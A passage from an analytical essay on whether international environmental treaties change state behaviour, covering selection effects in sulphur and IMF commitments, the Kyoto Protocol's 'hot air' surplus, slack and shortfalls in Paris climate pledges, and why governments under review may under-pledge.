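Nearly all of this large apparent effect came before the protocol had members. Governments could not sign until July 1985, and when Isaksen measured the effect from 1987, the year the protocol came into force, it was small and statistically insignificant. Her explanation is that governments cut emissions in anticipation of the protocol. They had been discussing sulphur since the 1979 convention, and if they knew that 1980 would be the base year, early cuts would count towards their targets. But countries that were already cutting emissions in the early 1980s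 may simply have been more willing to ratify. Isaksen acknowledges this possibility, and her method cannot exclude it, because matching countries on their emissions in the 1970s does not control for selection based on later cuts. If so, the 23 per cent reflects which countries signed rather than cuts caused by the protocol.

The evidence is better for nitrogen oxides, which also cause acid rain. In the Sofia Protocol of 1988, governments promised only to hold emissions at their 1987 level, so Isaksen could measure the effect from a year before the agreement rather than five. She found emissions 11 per cent below the synthetic baseline after five years and 18 per cent below it after ten. An earlier difference-in-differences study by Bratberg and colleagues estimated an effect of about 2.1 per cent a year, which is roughly the same after five years. Helm and Sprinz relied on a single expert,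 who thought the regime had made a difference of only about three percentage points, and they advised treating their nitrogen results with more caution for that reason.

### Do treaties constrain or screen?

Researchers also dispute how much selection explains compliance with Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. A state that accepts the article promises not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as imports, without the Fund's approval. Each member decides when to accept. In a study published in 2000, Simmons found that states that had accepted were less likely to impose restrictions, and concluded that the legal commitment restrained them.

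Suppose half of all states want open payments and never restrict them, while the other half restrict them in half of all years. If only the first group accepts Article VIII, the signatories will have a perfect record and the others a poor one, even though the commitment changed no state's behavior. An analyst could correct for this if wealth or dependence on trade identified the states that want open payments, but a government's preference for open markets may not appear in any dataset.

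von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tried to correct for the hidden reasons too. Her statistical model covers both the decision to sign and the later behaviour, and allows for unmeasured factors that influence both. With this correction, most of the apparent effect went away. She concluded that the commitment had little power to constrain states beyond the conditions that had led them to sign. The treaty had mainly screened them, by sorting those who would have complied from those who would not.

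Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a government may sign a treaty because it already favours open payments, and the commitment may still stop it from imposing a restriction in a later crisis. They also objected that von Stein's result depended on strong assumptions about how the unmeasured factors are distributed, and that selection explained little of the gap between her estimate and Simmons's original one. When they compared signatories with non-signatories that had closely similar measured characteristics, they found an effect close to Simmons's original estimate.

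These data can't settle the dispute. Matching removes only recorded differences between states, and von Stein was worried about unrecorded ones. Her correction accounts for those only if her assumption about them is right. The safest conclusion is that a raw comparison of signatories with non-signatories probably overstates the effect of Article VIII, though the estimate of how much depends on that assumption.

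### When the agreement changes the baseline

Comparing members with non-members also works only if the agreement didn't affect the non-members. Isaksen points out that new policies and technologies spread most easily to nearby, similar countries, which would otherwise make the best comparison. If the agreement leads those countries to cut emissions too, the analyst will underestimate its effect. But if factories move from members to non-members, emissions outside the agreement will rise, and its effect will look larger than it was.

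Helm and Sprinz estimate how much the sulphur regime reduced emissions in eleven western European countries that ratified the Helsinki Protocol and five that did not, including Britain and Spain. In their estimates, each group cut emissions by an average of just under eight percentage points more than it would have without the regime. If the estimates are right, a researcher who compared the two groups would find no effect, even though the regime had reduced emissions in both. The estimates rest on expert guesses, which are weak evidence, but they offer one possible explanation of why studies confined to Europe have so often found no effect.

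An agreement can change costs as well. Once most of the world had promised to give up CFCs, chemical companies could count on a market for substitutes. As the substitutes improved, switching became cheaper, even for countries that hadn't signed. A self-interested government would then cut its CFC use more than before. An analyst who uses the lower costs to estimate what that government would have done without a treaty will conclude that it didn't need one, but without the treaty the costs might have stayed high.

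The same difficulty arises when one agreement follows another. When governments negotiated the Oslo Protocol in 1994, they had already spent fifteen years under the air pollution convention, jointly monitoring how much pollution each country sent to its neighbours. That may have changed what they thought was in their interest. If so, Finus and Tjøtta could be right that the Oslo targets required little more than states would have done out of self-interest, even though the regime as a whole had achieved a good deal. An analyst has to decide whether to estimate what states would have done without only the latest protocol or without everything agreed since 1979. In Isaksen's study of the Helsinki Protocol, almost the whole effect depends on that choice.

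## What happened when Kyoto targets were looser than expected emissions?

A rough baseline is enough to judge very loose commitments as well as deep ones. Under the Kyoto Protocol, Russia and Ukraine accepted limits on greenhouse gases that they could expect to meet without doing anything. They could sell the allowances they did not need, so loose limits were worth money, and official registries recorded much of what happened to the surplus.

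### How the limits produced a surplus

The Protocol set each country's limit as a percentage of its emissions in a base year, usually 1990. For the first period, 2008 to 2012, a country received five years' worth of allowances at that level, each covering one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in another greenhouse gas. Afterwards it had to hand in one allowance for every tonne it had emitted. A country with allowances left over could sell them to one that had too few.

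Between 1990, when the Soviet Union still existed, and the Kyoto negotiations in 1997, the economies of the former Soviet bloc shrank drastically. Morel and Shishlov (2014) calculate in *Ex-post evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol* that annual emissions in the former communist countries with targets were already 2.22 billion tonnes below their base-year level. Yet their limits averaged only 1.9 per cent below the base year. Critics called the resulting surplus "hot air" because it did not come from cutting emissions below what they would have been anyway. The negotiators knew about the surplus and expected the United States to buy a large amount of it.

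Russia's limit was 100 per cent of its base-year emissions. The UNFCCC's *Final compilation and accounting report for the Russian Federation* (2016) gives the official figures, from which the surplus follows by subtraction:

| Russia | Billion tonnes of CO₂ equivalent |
|---|---|
| Base-year emissions | 3.32 |
| Allowances for 2008–2012 (five times the base year) | 16.62 |
| Actual emissions, 2008–2012 | 11.19 |
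| Surplus | 5.43 |

The surplus would have covered nearly two and a half more years of Russian emissions at the same rate. Russia's slack is measured from the baseline, so the surplus equals the slack only if the Protocol had no effect on Russia's emissions.

*The Kyoto Protocol Emission Allocations* (Victor, Nakicenovic and Victor, 2001), published before the commitment period began, compares Russia's limit with its projected carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels in six energy scenarios. Every scenario left a surplus. In the one that expert reviewers thought most likely, which assumed no new climate policy, the surplus was equivalent to 3.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 27 per cent of the limit. Russia's actual surplus, for all greenhouse gases, was 33 per cent. But in a scenario of rapid growth fuelled by coal, the surplus almost vanished. Russia's limit was very probably loose,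 though nobody in the late 1990s could be sure by how much.

Ukraine had the same limit, but its emissions fell further. Morel and Shishlov put its 2008–2012 emissions at 57 per cent below the base year and its surplus at 2.6 billion tonnes.

### A perfect record

In *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016) examined the final data. Of the 36 countries that took part fully, 27 kept their own emissions within their limits. The other nine exceeded theirs by a combined total of only about 1 per cent of the emissions the Protocol capped. They covered the excess with allowances or credits from elsewhere, so all 36 complied.

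The averages hide very different situations. Morel and Shishlov's slightly earlier figures, as changes from the base year, are:

| | Average limit | Emissions in 2008–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Former communist members | −1.9% | −40.6% |
| Other members | −6.1% | −9.2% |
| United States and Canada | −6.9% | +10.3% |

The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and Canada withdrew before the first period ended. The perfect record therefore leaves out two large emitters that were well over their limits.

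Shishlov and colleagues estimate that the 36 countries together emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their limits allowed. Hot air accounted for 2.2 billion of this surplus, so the group would have complied narrowly without it. If the United States and Canada had taken part, the surplus would have shrunk by a net 1 billion tonnes a year, and the group would still have complied. But with both countries and without the hot air, it would have exceeded its limit by about 0.8 billion tonnes a year. Morel and Shishlov, who leave out forests, put that excess at 1.2 billion. The figures that include the United States and Canada assume that the two countries would have emitted just as much if they had taken part, which may be too pessimistic.

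The financial crisis also helped countries meet their targets. Annual emissions in developed countries fell by 1.5 billion tonnes between 2007 and 2009, a drop that negotiators could not have foreseen when they set the targets in 1997. So even the western members' margin of about three percentage points is weak evidence that the Protocol changed anything.

Canada could have complied cheaply by buying credits, without cutting its own emissions. It was 728 million allowances short, and its government said that staying in Kyoto would mean sending $14 billion abroad. By 2014, however, the glut had pushed the price of some credits down to about ten cents a tonne. Morel and Shishlov calculate that Canada could have covered its whole deficit at that price for $70–80 million, although its own purchases would have raised the price somewhat.

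Ukraine, by contrast, broke the rules even though its emissions were far below its limit. Members had until November 2015 to move enough allowances into a retirement account to cover their emissions. Carbon Pulse, a news service for carbon markets, reported in *Ukraine in non-compliance with Kyoto Protocol* that the country had missed the deadline, although it held about 4 billion allowances against emissions of 2 billion tonnes. The UNFCCC's enforcement body noted in a 2016 decision that Ukraine's registry held enough units to cover its estimated emissions. According to the Climate Litigation Database, the body settled the matter in 2017.

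### Where the surplus went

Unused hot air does not add to emissions, but selling it can, if the buyer would otherwise have to cut its own emissions. Suppose one country has a baseline of 100 units and a limit of 105, and another has a baseline of 100 and a limit of 90. Without trading, the second country has to cut ten units. If it buys the first country's five spare units, it has to cut only five. Both countries comply either way, but trading halves the total cut.

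Most of the surplus went unsold. Eastern European countries exported a net total of about 800 million allowances and 630 million project credits, together about an eighth of the surplus over five years. Victor and colleagues had thought Russia and Ukraine might earn tens of billions of dollars, but the whole region earned only a few billion euros. The United States was no longer a buyer, and few of the remaining members needed allowances.

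Some buyers tried to ensure their money paid for real emission cuts. Japan bought allowances from the Czech Republic, Ukraine and Estonia through "green investment schemes", under which the sellers promised to spend the proceeds on reducing emissions. Estonia earned €388 million from such deals with several buyers. How much these schemes reduced emissions depends on whether the sellers would have paid for the same projects anyway.

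Other sales went through joint implementation. An investor paid for a project to reduce emissions in a country with a target, and received credits for the reduction. The host country had to cancel one of its own allowances for every credit it issued. This was meant to deter hosts from issuing credits for reductions that were not additional, meaning they would have happened without the scheme. A host that issued such credits would run short of allowances and have to cut emissions somewhere else. But a host with surplus allowances could cancel ones it would never have used, so it had little reason to check whether the reductions were additional.

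Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015) conclude in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* that about three-quarters of Joint Implementation credits probably did not represent additional reductions. They estimate that the credits may have allowed about 600 million tonnes of extra emissions worldwide. According to their policy brief of the same title, almost 872 million credits had been issued by March 2015. Morel and Shishlov found that more than 90 per cent of those issued by the start of 2014 came from Russia and Ukraine.

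The three-quarters figure is an estimate, because judging whether a project is additional requires its own baseline. But a comparison between Ukraine and France also suggests that slack made governments careless. Both hosted projects to reduce nitrous oxide from nitric acid factories. France, which had few allowances to spare, gave credits only for reductions below a strict baseline, while Ukraine used the most generous baseline it could.

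In Doha in 2012, governments tried to stop the old surplus from weakening the limits for the second period, from 2013 to 2020. They agreed that no country would receive more allowances a year than its average annual emissions in 2008–2010. Without this cap, Ukraine's pledge to stay 24 per cent below its base year would have let it emit 81 per cent more than it had in those three years. A country could carry over its old allowances, but could use them only to cover emissions above its official pledge and trade only a small quantity. To benefit from its surplus, Ukraine would in practice have had to change its pledge to a cut of 58 per cent.

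Russia refused to take on a target for the second period. In its *Report upon expiration of the additional period for fulfilling commitments* (2015), it asked to carry over no allowances. UNFCCC registry data for 2017 show 5.14 billion allowances still in its holding accounts.

### Did Kyoto change behaviour where its limits were tighter?

Western members' limits looked more demanding before the period began. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), a United Nations panel's review of climate research, cites a model in which countries with targets would have to cut their carbon dioxide emissions by 6.6 per cent if the United States stayed out and nobody used hot air. This figure estimates the Protocol's depth, and researchers disagree about the Protocol's effect.

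In *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, Almer and Winkler (2017) used synthetic control, which compares each member with a weighted average of places without a target. They used data on countries and individual US states, and found very little evidence that binding targets had reduced carbon dioxide emissions in the major emitters.

Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, reached the opposite conclusion using a generalised version of the method, which estimates the effect on many countries together. Countries that ratified emitted about 7 per cent less than they would have without the Protocol, according to *Yes, it was a success*, Climate Foresight's interview with her.

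These results may be less contradictory than they seem. A synthetic country never tracks a real one perfectly, and a 7 per cent gap in a single country can be hard to distinguish from normal variation in its emissions. Averaging over many countries makes a modest effect easier to detect, but it also makes the estimate vulnerable to anything else that lowered members' emissions relative to other countries', such as a recession that hit members harder.

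Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations*, studied 40 countries between 1995 and 2007 and tried to correct for the possibility that countries with falling emissions were more willing to accept targets. They used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would take on a Kyoto target, and based their estimate on that prediction. Court members were more likely to take on targets, and joining the court should not in itself affect emissions. The method works only if governments that like international courts do not also tend to favour stricter climate policy at home, which is debatable.

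They found that Kyoto targets reduced domestic emissions by about 7 per cent, close to Maamoun's figure. But the targets did not reduce countries' carbon footprints, which count the emissions from producing everything a country consumes, including imports. The ratio of imported to domestic emissions rose by about 14 percentage points. If production moved to countries without targets, members' cuts at home did little or nothing to reduce global emissions. The move would also have led researchers who compare members with those countries to overestimate Kyoto's effect.

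Morel and Shishlov's data only partly fit this account. Carbon dioxide emissions from western members' consumption rose 5.9 per cent between 1990 and 2011. But the value of their industrial output grew slightly between 1990 and 2010 while industry's direct emissions fell by about a fifth, so factories were not simply closing. Industry may have become cleaner, or it may have switched to cleaner products while members imported dirtier ones.

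The evidence of an effect is firmer for one policy connected with Kyoto, the EU's carbon market. Bayer and Aklin (2020), in *The European Union emissions trading system reduced CO2*, estimate that it cut emissions by about 1.2 billion tonnes between 2008 and 2016. This was 3.8 per cent of what emissions would otherwise have been, and almost half of the cut EU governments had promised under Kyoto. It is less clear how much credit the Protocol deserves. Morel and Shishlov think the Kyoto commitment encouraged the EU to act, but the EU approved its carbon market in 2003, when nobody knew whether the Protocol would take effect.

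### Was hot air a price worth paying?

The Protocol could take effect only if its members accounted for at least 55 per cent of industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States pulled out, the remaining countries needed Russia to reach that threshold, and Russia's ratification brought the Protocol into force in 2005. On this defence, no country would have had binding limits unless Russia was given generous ones. The surplus also did less harm than its size suggests. Russia would probably have emitted about as much outside the treaty, so hot air did harm only to the extent that somebody used it in place of a real cut.

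Membership also gave other countries some influence over a government whose limit required no emissions cuts. Reviewers found that Ukraine's emissions records were incomplete and that it had not acted on earlier advice. Ukraine lost the right to transfer credits abroad in late 2011 and regained it in 2012. The suspension mattered more to Ukraine because it had credits to sell.

It is harder to show that Russia needed such a large surplus to join. Russia ratified in 2004, arguably because the EU had agreed to support its bid for World Trade Organization membership, which suggests that the surplus alone was not enough. Victor and colleagues had predicted that Russia and Ukraine would leave once their surplus and the revenue from it ran out. Russia did decline a second target, but it still had billions of spare allowances at the time, and Japan and New Zealand, which had no comparable surplus,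 also declined.

The reaction to the Doha rules is better evidence that slack helped keep countries participating. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan said they might stay out of the second period because of the new restrictions and because the conference had adopted them over their objections. Basing allowances on recent emissions instead of 1990 levels would have removed most of their slack, but a country that stayed out would have had no limit.

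## Do Paris climate pledges ask for more than current policy delivers?

Analysts could measure Kyoto's slack from official accounts once the period was over. The Paris pledges for 2030 and 2035 are not due yet, so analysts compare them with a current-policy projection, which forecasts emissions under policies already adopted. A pledge has slack if projected emissions are below the pledged level, because the country can then meet it without any new policy. If they are above that level, the country has a shortfall and must do more to meet its pledge.

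A current-policy projection may include policies that a government adopted to meet its pledge, so it doesn't quite show what would have happened without the pledge. Comparing the pledge with the projection shows whether the pledge requires further action, which is easier to establish than whether it ever changed anything.

### The global gap

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) makes this comparison every year in its *Emissions Gap Report*. In the October 2026 edition, it estimates that the world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2025, measured as carbon dioxide equivalent. According to the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), if countries fully carried out their latest pledges, emissions would fall 5 to 8 per cent below that level by 2030 and 11 to 15 per cent by 2035. That works out at about 54 to 55 billion tonnes in 2030 and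 50 to 52 billion in 2035. Keeping the overshoot of 1.5°C as small as UNEP still thinks possible would require cutting emissions to about 32 billion tonnes in 2035.

The UNFCCC secretariat's estimate looks less favourable. Business Standard's *Current climate pledges will cut emissions by just 6% by 2035* (2026) reports it as a 6 per cent cut from 2019 levels by 2035, or 9 per cent if countries also fulfil their conditional pledges, which usually depend on foreign money or other help. But emissions rose between 2019 and 2025, so a smaller cut from the 2019 level can leave emissions about as low as a larger cut from the 2025 level.

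The pledges are only slightly tighter than current policies. UNEP found in its 2025 report that the G20's new pledges would put emissions in 2035 about 2.8 billion tonnes a year below their level under current policies, according to GreentechLead's *Emissions Gap Report 2025*. That difference is roughly 5 per cent of world emissions, and the estimate still included the United States' pledge.

The projections of warming by 2100 give a similar picture:

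| | UNEP 2025 | UNEP 2026 | Climate Action Tracker 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policies | 2.8°C | 2.8°C | 2.7°C |
| Pledges for 2030 and 2035 | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.6–2.7°C | 2.6°C |

UNEP's 2026 figures put warming at 2.7°C if countries meet only their unconditional pledges and 2.6°C if they also meet their conditional ones. Climate Action Tracker is an independent project that rates governments' climate plans.

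The projected temperatures are a poor measure of what the pledges require. To turn a pledge for 2035 into a temperature for 2100, UNEP has to assume that countries continue with similar efforts for another 65 years. The climate's response is also uncertain. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) gives a range of 2.2 to 3.4°C around the current-policy figure and almost the same range around the pledge figure. Much of that uncertainty affects both projections alike, so the difference between them is more reliable than either number, but a tenth of a degree is still a very small difference.

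Climate Action Tracker's method also hides slack in the pledges. When a country's pledge is weaker than its projected emissions, the analysts use the projection instead. Suppose two countries are each projected to emit 100 units, and one pledges a limit of 110 and the other a limit of 80. Their pledges total 190, which is 10 below their combined projection. Under Climate Action Tracker's rule, the first country counts as 100, so the pledges appear to require a cut of 20. The rule makes sense for forecasting temperatures, since a country is unlikely to emit more just because its pledge allows it to. But measuring the slack requires comparing each country's pledge with its own projection.

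### How the US withdrawal narrowed the gap

The gap between projected warming under pledges and under current policies shrank from 0.3–0.5°C in UNEP's 2025 edition to 0.1–0.2°C in its 2026 edition. It shrank because projected warming under pledges rose while the current-policy figure stayed the same, so the smaller gap doesn't show that governments had started to catch up with their promises.

The main reason is that the United States formally left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, so UNEP replaced the US pledge in its calculation with a projection of current US policies. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026) quotes a second reason from the report, revised estimates of past emissions. Apart from the US change, UNEP found little overall progress in aligning policies with pledges.

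Suppose one country is heading for 100 units of emissions and has pledged 95, while another is heading for 100 and has pledged 80. Together they are 25 units short. If the second country withdraws its pledge, the analyst enters 100 as both its projected and its pledged emissions, and the shortfall drops to 5 even though neither country has cut its emissions.

Último Segundo's *Emissões devem cair 18% até 2030 para frear aquecimento, diz ONU* (2026) reports that US decisions raised UNEP's projections of global emissions by about 0.9 billion tonnes in 2030 and 1.5 billion in 2035. Projected warming under current policies did not change, so most of the increase was probably in the projection for pledges. If so, the US pledge had accounted for around half of the 2.8 billion tonnes by which the G20's pledges went beyond current policies. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from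 different editions.

The United States was not on course to keep its pledge. Its emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, more than any other country's. In the 2025 edition, UNEP had already raised its projection of US emissions by about a billion tonnes after the Trump administration reversed earlier climate policies. That reversal widened the gap between the US pledge and US policy, although the pledge was no more demanding than before. A large shortfall can therefore reflect an ambitious pledge or a government that has abandoned its policies.

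Leaving the US pledge out is reasonable in a forecast, but it would make a record of kept promises look better than it should. A count of the remaining members in 2030 will omit what would probably have been one of the largest failures, much as the Kyoto record omitted Canada.

### Which G20 members have slack?

The G20 countries and the European Union produce about three-quarters of the world's emissions. In the 2026 edition of its Emissions Gap Report, UNEP judges that only six G20 members will probably meet their unconditional 2030 targets under current policies. The 2025 edition counted seven as likely to meet their targets and nine as off track or uncertain, according to Japan Beyond Coal's *UN "Emissions Gap Report 2025"*.

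The table combines the two editions. The six likely successes and the verdict on the EU come from the 2026 edition. The members marked "off track or uncertain" are the eight that Health Policy Watch named from the 2025 edition, apart from the United States. None of them is among the six likely successes.

| G20 member | 2030 target under current policies | 2035 target compared with current policies |
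|---|---|---|
| China | Likely to meet | Probably slack at the lower end of its range |
| India | Likely to meet | Likely to meet |
| Russia | Likely to meet | Slack |
| Türkiye | Likely to meet | Slack of about 20% |
| Indonesia, South Africa | Likely to meet | Target submitted |
| European Union | Inconclusive | Target submitted |
| Brazil | Off track or uncertain | Large shortfall (2025 edition) |
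| Canada, Japan, South Korea, United Kingdom | Off track or uncertain | Target submitted |
| Australia, Mexico | Not among the likely successes | Target submitted |
| Argentina, Saudi Arabia | Off track or uncertain | No new target |
| United States | Pledge removed | No new target |

A country can be on track to keep its promise while its emissions rise. Ekonomim's *İklim krizinde kritik eşik*, which draws on a BBC report, contrasts Türkiye's rising emissions with falling emissions in economies such as Britain and Japan. Yet Türkiye will probably meet its 2030 target, while UNEP's 2025 edition projected that Britain and Japan would miss theirs. This resembles the earlier example of State A and State B, except that British and Japanese emissions might have fallen without any pledge.

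India can meet its pledge while its emissions grow. It promises to cut emissions per unit of economic output by 47 per cent between 2005 and 2035, according to Rai's *India likely to meet climate targets*. If its economy were four times as large in 2035 as in 2005, its emissions could more than double within that target. India also promises that about 60 per cent of its electricity capacity will not use fossil fuels by 2035. It passed 50 per cent ahead of schedule, according to Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2025). UNEP expects India to meet its 2035 targets under current policies. Among G20 members with a new unconditional target, India is the only one whose target does not imply lower emissions in 2035 than in 2030, according to The New Indian Express's *India's emissions remain low per capita despite economic growth, says UNEP*.

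A pledge like this may still be fair, whatever its depth. India emits 3.1 tonnes per person, less than half the world average of 6.4, and many people would say it should have room to grow.

### Türkiye's cut of 466 million tonnes

Türkiye has pledged to emit no more than 643 million tonnes in 2035. Its government describes this as a cut of 466 million tonnes, or 42 per cent. Ekonomim's *İklim zirvesi öncesi dikkat çeken tablo* explains that the cut is from a hypothetical scenario in which Türkiye takes no further steps to limit emissions and reaches 1,109 million tonnes. Other comparisons give very different results:

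| Compared with | Million tonnes | The pledged limit is |
|---|---|---|
| Government's reference scenario for 2035 | 1,109 | 466 lower |
| Actual emissions in 2025 | 611 | 32 higher |
| UNEP's current-policy projection for 2035 | About 514 | About 129 higher |

The reference scenario is hard to believe. To reach 1,109 million tonnes, emissions would have to grow by about 6 per cent a year for ten years. They grew by 4.2 per cent in 2025, when Türkiye had the second-largest increase in the G20 by volume. UNEP instead compares the target with current policies. Türkiye needs no additional policies to meet it, which UNEP takes as a sign that the target is not ambitious enough. UNEP criticises Russia for the same reason.

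UNEP's projection is uncertain too. It implies that Turkish emissions will fall by about a sixth in ten years, although they have just risen. If they kept growing at the 2025 rate, they would pass the pledged limit in 2027. The figures may also not be comparable, since the 2025 estimate leaves out forests and other land use. The slack could therefore be much smaller than 129 million tonnes. But Türkiye could hold its emissions at their current level and still meet a pledge that it presents as a cut of two-fifths.

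### China's target for 2035

In September 2025, President Xi Jinping announced that China would cut its net greenhouse gas emissions by 7 to 10 per cent from their peak by 2035. This was China's first pledge to make an absolute cut across its whole economy.

China emits about 11.4 tonnes per person, or roughly 16 billion tonnes a year for 1.4 billion people. If that is close to the peak, the pledged cut of 7 to 10 per cent amounts to 1.1 to 1.6 billion tonnes. In its 2025 edition, UNEP projected that under current policies China's emissions would peak around 2025 and then fall by up to 1.4 billion tonnes by 2030, mainly because the country was building renewable power so quickly. A fall of 1.4 billion tonnes would take China past 7 per cent about five years early and close to 10 per cent.

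However, "up to" allows for a smaller fall. If emissions fell by only half a billion tonnes by 2030, China would then have to cut faster to reach even 7 per cent by 2035. The lower end of the target probably has slack, but the upper end may not. Because the pledge is a range, China could claim success at 7 per cent.

The target also depends on China's peak emissions, which nobody knows yet. If the limit is 7 per cent below the peak, each extra tonne that China emits in its peak year raises the 2035 limit by 0.93 tonnes. A peak of 16 billion tonnes would give a limit of 14.9 billion, and a peak of 17 billion would give 15.8 billion. The difference between these limits is nearly as large as the minimum cut of 7 per cent. China may already be close to its peak, since its emissions rose by less than 0.1 per cent in 2025, but a peak is certain only in hindsight.

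Cheap solar power can also make a pledge easier to meet after a government has made it. Since 2015, the world's solar capacity has grown seven times faster than UNEP's scenarios assumed at the time, which would help to explain why older targets now look easy. It explains China's 2035 target less well, because by 2025 the solar boom was well under way and China was leading it.

Even a loose pledge can involve a large cut in emissions. A cut of 1.1 billion tonnes is almost twice what Türkiye emits in a year. Comparing the new 2035 targets with those for 2030, UNEP expects only the European Union to make a larger reduction than China. But it is unclear how much of that reduction the pledge requires beyond what China's energy policy is already producing.

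### The pledges that countries are missing

Only six of the sixteen G20 members with national pledges to assess are likely to meet their 2030 Paris targets under current policies. This count treats the European Union and its member states as one member and leaves out the United States and the African Union. Under Kyoto, by contrast, all 36 full participants complied. If governments had pledged under Paris only what they were going to do anyway, almost all of them would now be on course.

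Paris has no penalties, yet many large economies have promised more than they are doing. This is a problem for the simplest version of Downs and colleagues' argument, that without enforcement states promise only what is easy. One possible reason for the gap is that a target ten years away often falls to a different government. Another is that a government risks little by breaking a pledge nobody enforces, so one that wants to look ambitious can promise too much. In either case, a demanding pledge is evidence of restraint only once a government acts on it.

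Some of these pledges have become harder to keep since governments made them. South Korea has promised to cut its emissions by 53 to 61 per cent between 2018 and 2035. Segye Ilbo's *1.5도 지킬 창 닫혔다”… 남은 건 '되돌리기' 싸움* reports that plans for large industrial projects raised the forecast for the country's peak electricity demand in 2040 by up to 26.8 gigawatts in four months. Climate Action Tracker worries that demand from data centres and chip factories will make South Korea more dependent on fossil fuels. It also points out that the target leaves room for South Korea to count cuts made abroad and carbon it captures or removes. The country could therefore meet the target with smaller cuts at home than the headline figure suggests.

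Canada's government is moving away from its target. The Climate Action Tracker report's lead author says Canada, the United States and New Zealand are rolling back climate policy to an astonishing degree. This rollback would widen Canada's shortfall even if its pledge had been modest.

The Paris pledges vary too widely in how much they demand to be a simple case of high compliance with shallow promises. Türkiye and Russia have pledged less than their current policies are likely to deliver, and China probably has too at the lower end of its range. Brazil has pledged much more than its policies deliver, as the United States had before it left the agreement. When analysts add all the pledges together, the slack in some hides part of the shortfall in others.

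### Do current policies owe something to Paris?

Comparing pledges with current policies understates the effect of a pledge that has worked. Suppose a country would have emitted 100 units, pledges 70, and then passes laws that bring its projected emissions down to 70. An analyst who compares the pledge with current policies will find no difference and may conclude that the pledge required no cut, when it caused a cut of 30 units.

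Climate policies reduce emissions. UNEP's 2026 edition draws on more than 220 evaluations, which found that electricity-sector policies cut emissions by an average of 9 per cent compared with having no such policies. For carbon taxes and emissions trading, the reductions ranged from 5 to 13 per cent. These evaluations do not show why governments adopted the policies. The NewClimate Institute's *Little change in warming outlook now for four years* credits Paris with national reforms that would probably not have happened otherwise. However, the institute is one of the groups behind Climate Action Tracker, and how much Paris contributed is hard to determine.

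This caution matters most for the 2030 targets, because governments set most of them several years ago, long enough for the targets to have influenced the policies that now make them look easy. It matters less for the slack in Türkiye's 2035 target. A new pledge cannot have caused policies already in place, so if at submission it allows more emissions than those policies are expected to produce, it requires no further cut. The pledge could still matter if it stopped a later government from abandoning those policies.

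## Do governments promise less when they expect to be scored?

A government that expects a pass-or-fail review has a reason to under-pledge, which means promising less than it expects to deliver so that it will pass even with some bad luck. Türkiye's current policies seem likely to beat its 2035 target, but its government may have set a loose target out of caution rather than unwillingness to act.

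### The safety margin

Suppose a government expects to emit 100 units in the target year if it makes no special effort, though a cold winter or an economic boom could push emissions higher. Suppose too that the possible outcomes follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 5, so about two-thirds of them lie between 95 and 105.

If the government pledges 100, it has only an even chance of passing. For a 90 per cent chance, it needs a limit that emissions would exceed only one time in ten. On a normal curve, that limit is 1.28 standard deviations above the average:

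100 + 1.28 × 5 = 106.4

The government can probably pass without restraining its emissions at all. If a hundred governments in the same position pledged this way, about ninety would pass, and the hundred would beat their targets by an average of 6.4 units (the expected slack). The agreement would have had no effect on their emissions.

The pledge gets looser if the government is less sure of its forecast or wants to be surer of passing:

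| Standard deviation | Pledge for a 90% chance of passing | Pledge for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 102.6 | 104.7 |
| 5 | 106.4 | 111.6 |
| 10 | 112.8 | 123.3 |

How sure the government wants to be of passing depends on the penalty for failing. Suppose it loses one point of public goodwill for each unit it loosens its pledge, and 28.5 points if it fails the review. At a pledge of 106.4, loosening by one more unit would cut the risk of failure by about 3.5 percentage points. That would save about one point of goodwill on average, the same amount the government would lose by loosening, so it stops there. If the penalty doubles to 57 points, it will loosen its pledge to about 108.7 and have a 96 per cent chance of passing.

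Downs and colleagues argued that deep agreements need strong enforcement. Where states write their own commitments, stronger enforcement may also lead them to write looser ones.

Caution could explain a good deal of slack. Türkiye's pledge left an estimated 129 million tonnes of room. A government that wanted a 90 per cent chance of meeting its pledge would leave that much if its forecast had a standard deviation of about 100 million tonnes, a fifth of the projected emissions. That much uncertainty is not absurd in a ten-year forecast for a fast-growing economy, but caution doesn't explain why the government presented the pledge as a large cut.

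The closest evidence on real pledges comes from *Commitment Ambiguity and Ambition in Climate Pledges* (Tørstad and Wiborg, 2023), which analysed all the pledges under the Paris Agreement. Tørstad and Wiborg argue that a government unsure of how much it can cut emissions will pledge cautiously, because voters, campaigners and other states will criticise it if it falls short. As they expected, vague pledges were less ambitious than precise ones. The pattern was stronger in democracies, where a government has more to fear from breaking its word. In a survey experiment in five democracies, public support for a climate agreement depended more on whether countries were likely to comply than on how ambitious the agreement was.

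The finding fits the example, but vagueness is an imperfect sign of uncertainty. A government may know exactly what it plans to do and write a vague pledge to hide it. A state with few trained officials may struggle both to write a precise pledge and to cut emissions. Tørstad and Wiborg also measure ambition by the warming a pledge implies, not by how far the pledge departs from the country's own baseline.

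### The ratchet effect

A government may also hold back because it expects that meeting one target will bring a stricter one. Soviet planners often raised a factory's quota after it beat the last one, so managers learned not to exceed their quotas by much. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

Under Paris, each new pledge must go beyond the last one, which rewards a loose first pledge. A government that starts at 106.4 can pledge 104 next time and 102 after that, and expect to pass without cutting anything. One that starts at 95 has to pledge less than 95 next time.

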